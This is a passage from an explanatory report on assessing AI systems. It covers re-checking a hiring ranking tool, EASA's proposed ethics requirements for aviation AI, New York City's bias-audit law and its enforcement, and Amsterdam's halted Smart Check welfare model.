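- The employer goes back to version 3.2 until the assessor has tested version 3.3, and the assessor collects more data on the gap between women and men.

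A warning on the recruiters' screen would not be enough, because it would not make either refuted claim true. The first restriction adds about six hours of work per vacancy, at a minute and a half for each of the 250 applications below the top fifty. The employer may decide that the tool is no longer worth paying for.

### Keeping the decision valid

An approval applies to a particular version, group of users and context, any of which can change soon afterward. Under the German standard, a result covers only the assessed version and lapses if the purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially or someone significantly modifies the system.

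The hard part is deciding which modifications count. The European Commission (2025) has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The full version defines a substantial modification by reference to the supplier's original conformity assessment. In the simplified version, the test is whether a change after delivery affects the system's compliance with the clauses. A private employer would do better to copy the simplified wording, because the employer can test the effect of a change but may never see the provider's assessment.

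Both definitions cover only changes to the system. If half of the recruiters leave, the tool stays the same, but the planted-error results describe people who no longer work there. The contract should therefore list other triggers.

| What happens | What the assessor checks again |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the tool or the model it runs on | Fairness, robustness and explanations |
| The employer moves the cut-off | Fairness, and whether recruiters look below the new cut-off |
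| Many recruiters leave, or their workload rises sharply | Planted errors |
| The head of recruitment leaves | Whether her successor can suspend the tool |
| The employer uses the tool for other jobs | Every claim, starting with its wording |
| A complaint reveals a kind of error that the case does not cover | The claim it affects, and similar past decisions |
| A year passes with none of these | A sample of each kind of evidence |

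These checks take less work with an assurance case than with a score such as 0.75, because an assurance case puts each claim next to the evidence it depends on, so reviewers can see which test to repeat.

Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on another company's language model, which that company can update without telling anyone. To detect such updates, the employer can have the tool score the same 200 invented job applications every week. If the scores move by more than their normal variation, something has changed, even if the provider's release notes don't mention it.

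Routine monitoring also needs a rule about false alarms. If the employer tests for a gap between women and men every month at the 5% level, a tool with no gap has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Testing at about the 0.4% level reduces that chance to 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. A sensible compromise is to collect more data after a weak signal and suspend the tool only after a strong one. The employer should monitor the benefits too, because there is less reason to accept the ranking tool's risks if it stops saving time. In the taxi example, Porter and colleagues imagine a council that publishes air-quality data and re-evaluates the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard.

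Complaints can expose faults that are too rare for the monthly statistical tests to detect. For example, the applicant who wrote in March that the tool had overlooked her diploma may have found an error that affects five people a year. A fall in complaints is harder to interpret, since applicants may be more satisfied or may have stopped expecting an answer.

The contract also has to specify what happens between a trigger and the end of the new check. If the trigger is a new version, the employer can keep using the old one until the tests are done. If the provider has switched the old one off, the head of recruitment suspends the tool and the recruiters read the applications themselves.

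## Ethics assessment in aviation certification

Unlike the employer, who could ignore the assessor's report and keep using the ranking tool, an aircraft manufacturer needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA is now adding an ethics assessment to the evidence it will expect for AI.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take them into account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, as a response to those requirements.

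### Four levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves for people to do. The descriptions below follow a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without dealing with a user or feeding a decision | Software that sorts engine data in the background |
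| 1: assistance | Supports a person who gathers information or decides | A cockpit aid that compares airports for a diversion |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Takes some decisions or actions itself, under human oversight | A tool that issues routine instructions while an air traffic controller supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone that nobody is steering |

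Level 2 has two grades, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B), and the second gives the AI a larger part.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a real candidate for Level 1, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which describes the design. But if a tired crew accepts every suggestion in practice, the aid works much like a Level 2 system, while its Level 1 label still determines which ethics requirements apply.

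### Eight objectives from one checklist

In March 2024, EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet law. The paper starts from ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, and rewords the questions for aviation. In EASA's view, its technical objectives cover most of the questions on oversight, robustness and transparency. For the rest, it wrote eight ethics objectives (ET-01 to ET-08). Nearly all of them come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept.

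| Objective | What the applicant must show | Expected evidence | Measurable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | It has assessed the system's ethics | A written assessment, ideally following ALTAI | None |
| ET-02 | The system carries no risk of overreliance, attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | Tests that users can oversee the system | For oversight only, if the applicant sets one |
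| ET-03 | It complies with data protection law | A record or an impact assessment | None |
| ET-04 | It has avoided unfair bias that could harm performance or safety | Policies, procedures or controls that make developers aware of bias | None |
| ET-05 | Users know that they are dealing with AI and what it records about them | A manual, or a notice in the system | Yes: the information is there or it isn't |
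| ET-06 | It has analysed and reduced harm to health and the environment | Analysis of energy, emissions, noise, fuel and extra traffic | Quantities, but no limits |
| ET-07 | It has identified the new skills users need and closed gaps in training | A comparison with past practice, then training and mentoring | None |
| ET-08 | It has assessed and reduced the risk that users lose skills | Training, with an evaluation of skills at the end | Yes, once someone defines "adequate" proficiency |

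This goes further than ALTAI's "Did you" questions, because most of the objectives require a result and a regulator reads the answer. But the expected evidence is sometimes much weaker than the objective. ET-04, for example, requires the applicant to avoid unfair bias, but the means of compliance is to raise awareness among the people who build the system.

ET-02 has a different problem, which is that a human factors test for overreliance doesn't measure attachment. EASA distinguishes attachment, an emotional bond, from overreliance, which concerns trust and dependence. It treats reliance as acceptable if the user can still perform oversight. A test can check that, but a pilot may be able to oversee an assistant she is attached to. Nor can any trial establish "no risk". If 40 pilots used the assistant in a simulator and none showed signs of attachment, up to about 7% of pilots might still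 develop it. The applicant would also need an argument from the design, for instance that the assistant has no personality, gives no praise and never prompts the pilot to come back to it.

The scheme omits some of ALTAI's questions. EASA leaves parts of accountability, and the wider effects on jobs and democracy, to other authorities. That is appropriate for a safety agency, but an applicant could satisfy EASA without anyone else ever asking those questions.

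### What the 2025 proposal kept

*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists three specific ethics requirements in the rulemaking, in addition to the general duty to carry out an assessment.

The first requirement concerns unfair bias in both the data and the trained model, and applies at every level. In Waller's wording, it no longer includes the 2024 concept paper's condition that the bias could affect performance or safety. The change matters for a rostering tool that gives older cabin crew the worst shifts, for example, because under the 2024 wording an applicant could have replied that the flights were just as safe.

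The second requirement rules out attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation, but only at Level 2, and it doesn't mention overreliance. Overreliance arguably belongs under human factors, but limiting the ban on manipulation to Level 2 is harder to justify. A Level 1 aid can affect the flight only by influencing what the pilot thinks, so any manipulation would occur in how it presents the options. For example, a diversion aid that always shows the airline's cheapest airport first, in green, could influence hundreds of decisions even though pilots make all of them.

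The third requirement, also for Level 2 only, is that the system and its planned use have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". This requirement has no counterpart among the eight objectives, and there is no obvious way to measure it. An applicant could submit survey results, a record of consultation with crews and a written argument, but someone would still have to decide whose acceptance counts.

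EASA has begun to collect opinions. Waller reports a survey of 231 aviation professionals, who rated their comfort, trust and acceptance in situations such as monitoring a pilot's physiological data. The average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Most respondents were senior, about 80% were men, and about a fifth worked for national aviation authorities, so the average is weak evidence of passengers' views. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that EASA was preparing a large public survey, which would cover whether people want operators to be able to intervene at any moment, among other topics. Even a good survey would not produce a threshold, because passengers might accept heart-rate monitors on pilots while the pilots had sound reasons to refuse them.

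The professionals gave 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI, and only 6% concerned a danger to aviation safety. More of them wanted EASA's oversight on loss of skills (76.5%) than on any other issue. Loss of skills is not among the three requirements, although the human factors rules may cover part of it.

### The bias objective applied to an air traffic assistant

When a controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it in a read-back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Suppose a company builds an assistant that also listens and alerts the controller when the read-back is wrong. This is a Level 1 system, so the bias requirement applies. For example, the assistant may understand some accents less well than others.

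The company first defines the conditions in which the assistant will work, including the airports, radio quality and range of accents. It then needs wrong read-backs to test with, and these are scarce. If pilots get one in a hundred wrong, it needs about 40,000 recordings to find 400 wrong read-backs. The company can ask pilots to record deliberate mistakes, but should check the results against some real mistakes, since people may speak more clearly when acting.

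| | Accents common in the training data | Accents rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong read-backs tested | 400 | 400 |
| Missed by the assistant | 8 (2%) | 24 (6%) |

The gap is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 6.7, so chance is a poor explanation. EASA's objective does not specify whether four points is too many, but the company can take a limit from its safety assessment. Suppose that assessment assumes the assistant misses at most 5% of wrong read-backs, and that both groups of pilots make mistakes equally often. At an airport where 10% of pilots have the rarer accents, the overall miss rate is 2.4% and the assistant passes. At an airport where 80% do, the overall miss rate is 5.2% and it fails. If the 5% limit applied to each group separately, the assistant would fail at both airports.

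The assistant can also raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of correct read-backs from the first group and 4% from the second, pilots in the second group have to repeat correct read-backs four times as often. Under the 2024 wording, the company would have had to consider whether the extra radio traffic affects safety, but under Waller's version the difference could count as unfair bias even if safety is unaffected.

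The company could record more of the rarer accents, retrain the model and test it on fresh recordings. The concept paper's data requirements support this, because they cover how representative the data is and how independent the test set is from the training set. Another objective, SA-03, requires metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for use in service. A random sample of 500 read-backs would contain only about five wrong ones, so the company should also investigate every miss that a controller reports. An awareness policy could satisfy ET-04, whose expected evidence includes none of this work.

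### Comments and the state of the rules

The consultation opened on 10 November 2025. EASA's register shows that it stayed open for four months, until 10 March 2026, rather than the three months reported in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

Pilots' associations object to the idea behind Level 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority. It also wants pilots' data to be used only with their collective consent, and pilots to share in any commercial benefit. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, likewise insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them. Pilots' interest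 in protecting their jobs is no reason to dismiss the argument, because an overseer who only watches may be badly placed to take over.

Industry responded more warmly. The regulatory team at CAE, a simulator and training company, told Halldale that the proposal sets high-level requirements without trying to define the technology. However, CAE had helped to shape the proposal. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists it in the rulemaking group, along with Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1, since EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. If that forecast holds, two of the three ethics requirements will have no approved system to apply to before then.

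EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be and bars certified systems from learning during operation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone operators' guide, adds that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA also told the Asian and Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

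In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal. The second proposal, planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields such as air operations, had not appeared. The guidance has moved faster than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third version of the concept paper, which extends to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Objectives about a user's attachment or skills are less relevant at that level, and the people still at risk are passengers and those on the ground.

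### What carries over to other sectors

Aviation regulators can make demands like these because they already have the institutions to enforce them. EU law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report certain occurrences, normally within 72 hours, and protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. Manufacturers must collect and analyse such reports and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions, and the authority can order a fix across the fleet. If hiring worked this way, the complaint about the overlooked accounting diploma would have reached every employer that uses the ranking tool.

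Airline pilots normally take a proficiency check in a simulator every six months, so an airline can compare their manual flying before and after it introduces an assistant. The earlier checks give ET-08 a baseline. Hiring research has barely begun to study how assistants affect recruiters' unaided judgment, but an employer could copy the method cheaply by having recruiters judge the same kind of unranked applications twice a year.

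Aviation's other advantages are harder to copy. Pilots share the danger, while a recruiter loses nothing when the tool wrongly rejects an accountant. The people involved in a near miss can also see it, whereas the accountant never learns that there was anything to report. Reporting also depends on trust. The air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA (2025) asks what liability controllers will have if they are advised, or even required, to obey a machine. If controllers expect to be blamed for overriding it, they will probably override less and report less.

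Aviation certification uses numerical limits for failures, but no comparable figure exists for manipulation or unfairness, even within aviation. An "extremely improbable" failure occurs less than once in a billion hours of operation. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers rely on design analysis and controlled development. Fairness is easier to assess in hiring, where the ranking tool produces thousands of comparable decisions a year.

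Machinery will test how well the sectoral approach works outside aviation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to identify in advance which data a system must record for continuing safety checks. Machinery law would need a similar provision, and would also need to oblige someone to read the data.

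### Complete specifications

Developers of conventional flight software write down what it must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test the code against the requirements. They must remove or justify any code they can't trace to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) examines what lessons aviation certification offers for AI governance.

EASA accepts that the behaviour of an AI system that learns from data may be hard to describe fully through requirements. Nobody can write a requirement for each of a neural network's millions of parameters, or list every way a pilot might pronounce "descend". The agency therefore focuses on specifying what can be described fairly completely, including the operating conditions, the data and the performance the model must reach.

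The documents that govern AI are a better fit because they are finite and a reader can check them clause by clause. Each duty should have a person responsible, a deadline, a record and a rule for what happens if that person fails to act. If the employer's complaints policy had no rule for a recruiter who forwards a complaint to the provider, this check could have caught the gap before the audit did, though it would not have shown whether anyone followed the policy.

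The same check is awkward for EASA because the ban on "socially unacceptable characteristics", as Waller words it, does not specify who decides what is unacceptable or by what standard. A flight software reviewer would send back a requirement written that way.

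## What checks have caught and missed in hiring and welfare

EASA's ethics requirements are not in force yet, so nobody knows what they would catch. New York City has already checked AI systems used in hiring, and Amsterdam has checked them in welfare. Outsiders have studied how well those checks worked.

### What a New York bias audit contains

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer may use one to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the minimum audit. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, or its "scoring rate" if the tool gives scores, and divides it by the highest group's rate, as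 in the four-fifths guideline, to get an "impact ratio". The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

The employer has to publish the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

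Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act on the results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied with it, although discrimination law still applies.

Suppose 120 women and 180 men apply for an accounting post in New York, and the employer uses the ranking tool to score them. The city's rules define the scoring rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. If 56 women and 94 men score above it, the impact ratio is 0.89. But the recruiters interview almost entirely from the top fifty, which contains 15 women and 35 men. The ratio for that group is 0.64. An auditor may report this second figure but doesn't have to.

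The audit also leaves out age and disability. It doesn't take account of who was qualified, so it can't test equal opportunity. The auditor can drop any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in the trainee programme would mean any group of fewer than 40 people. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so a gap caused by one employer's settings can disappear in the average. The audit covers none of the assessor's other three claims.

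Even so, a published ratio of 0.64 would be valuable to a rejected applicant, who might otherwise have to sue to get it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit.

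The employer that uses the ranking tool could say that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than their own reading. The planted-error test is good evidence against that, because in ordinary weeks the recruiters left 26 of 40 strong applicants where the tool had put them. But the law doesn't require such a test, and outsiders can't run one.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers had posted. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each.

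| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, and some may have hidden an audit or never commissioned one. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students could also have missed documents. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

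The posted results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, drew on 16 interviews and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. People in the audit industry told the researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

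Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum city penalty, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. If 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 38 of those don't publish, the public sees 62 audits, of which only two, or 3%, have a ratio below 0.8. The published ratios are therefore compatible with a market in which unfair tools are common, but they don't prove that such tools are common.

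Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also propose requiring employers to file audits in one public place. Both changes would make a missing audit easier to interpret.

### Weak enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

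In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. To complain, an applicant also needs to know that a tool scored her, and an employer that ignores the law probably won't send her the notice.

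The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The documents were good enough to reveal the problems, but the department had not checked them properly.

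Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The refusal to look for violations without a complaint is probably the most damaging, because an employer that posts nothing is unlikely to attract one. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it did.

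Enforcement may improve under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over the department in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws against AI companies. But Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a review of his first months, lists actions over delivery workers' pay, hotel fees and employment agencies, and none over hiring algorithms. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

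These three weaknesses need different remedies. More inspectors would not make the audits cover disability, and a broader audit would not affect an employer that says its tool is exempt. Outsiders found the weaknesses by searching websites, interviewing auditors and phoning the hotline, and the bias audits revealed none of them.

### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers were flagging about 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation does harm. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them.

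It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each factor affects the score. The model used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The investigative newsroom worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Before launch, the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model gave these figures:

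| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated by mistake. But a group's false positive share also depends on how many of its members need investigating. If 90% of a group need investigating, the share can't exceed 10%, even if the model flags every innocent person in the group. Among people who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged, which is the comparison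 an innocent applicant would probably care about. By the last measure, the model seemed to favour non-Dutch applicants.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and it did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had nearly equal false positive shares, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in the summer of 2023.

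| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model also sent more people for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it.

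### What the pilot revealed

The tests before launch found the first bias without harming anyone but missed the second, which appeared only on new applications. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says you can only really determine discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test suggests this is a little too strong, because a trial run without consequences can find some discrimination earlier.

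A careful reader of the files might have predicted the excess investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was likely to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Part of that reversal could be chance. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review story, reports that the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.92 to 1.61. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

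The investigators' judgement may also have affected the results, because they decided whether a flag was wrong, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, flags on Dutch applicants would look mistaken more often, even if the model treated both groups alike. The same problem arises when a hiring panel shares the tool's prejudice.

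It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. According to the Pulitzer Center, caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" show that the model did not discriminate, and the team wanted perhaps another year of testing. Stopping was more defensible, since any mistake in the meantime would have harmed applicants.

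Outside tests revealed a further problem. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, to Lighthouse Reports' knowledge. The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked, and that reweighting had widened the gap for full-time parents. The method still depends on trusting the city, which could have invented the totals and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the method would suit the ranking tool's provider, which could run an assessor's tests without releasing any applications.

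### The Participation Council's objection

Amsterdam also consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, lists three assessments, including one on data protection.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer factors and to drop age. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

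Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input on the algorithm's design and use as valuable. That is fair for the design, but an assessor who found only that description in the file would not learn that the council had asked the city to stop.

People disagree about what the case shows. On one view, verification worked because the city decided in advance what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people, and stopped when it fell short. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is small compared with the damage from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

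One objection is that the city tested for the wrong thing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, acknowledged that it had used every recommended tool for responsible AI, but still thought the project was a fundamentally bad idea. He asked whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

Each view is right about a different claim. The pilot produced useful results on whether the model treated groups equally and chose cases better than caseworkers did, but it could not show whether the city should score applicants at all. If the model had passed, the city would probably have continued, and the council would have had the same objection.

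Better safeguards might not have changed the council's mind. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it. This is a reason to settle openly whether to use AI at all before spending years on bias tests, though it doesn't give recipients a veto. Elected members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to begin. A process audit could have found this gap much earlier by checking who had the authority to decide on the objection.

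Discrimination also continued after the city stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. An assessor who refuses a tool should therefore test the process that will replace it.

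### Whether mandatory checks change anything

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The city has no central collection of audits that would show a trend, and no figures on how fairly employers hired without automated hiring tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. This effect of the law helps applicants only if the recruiters are fairer than the software. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools.

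The department's promises to improve also need checking. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, August 2026) reported that the city had only partially carried out the state's 2023 recommendations on the city's use of AI.

Amsterdam's tests changed a decision because the team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. New York doesn't require employers to drop a tool with a bad ratio, and employers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to publish one. The employer using the ranking tool could avoid both problems by agreeing in its contract to publish every audit and to suspend the tool if the gap exceeds a stated limit. If the panel of past applicants objects to ranking people by software at all, the employer's board should answer in writing before it pays for the first test.
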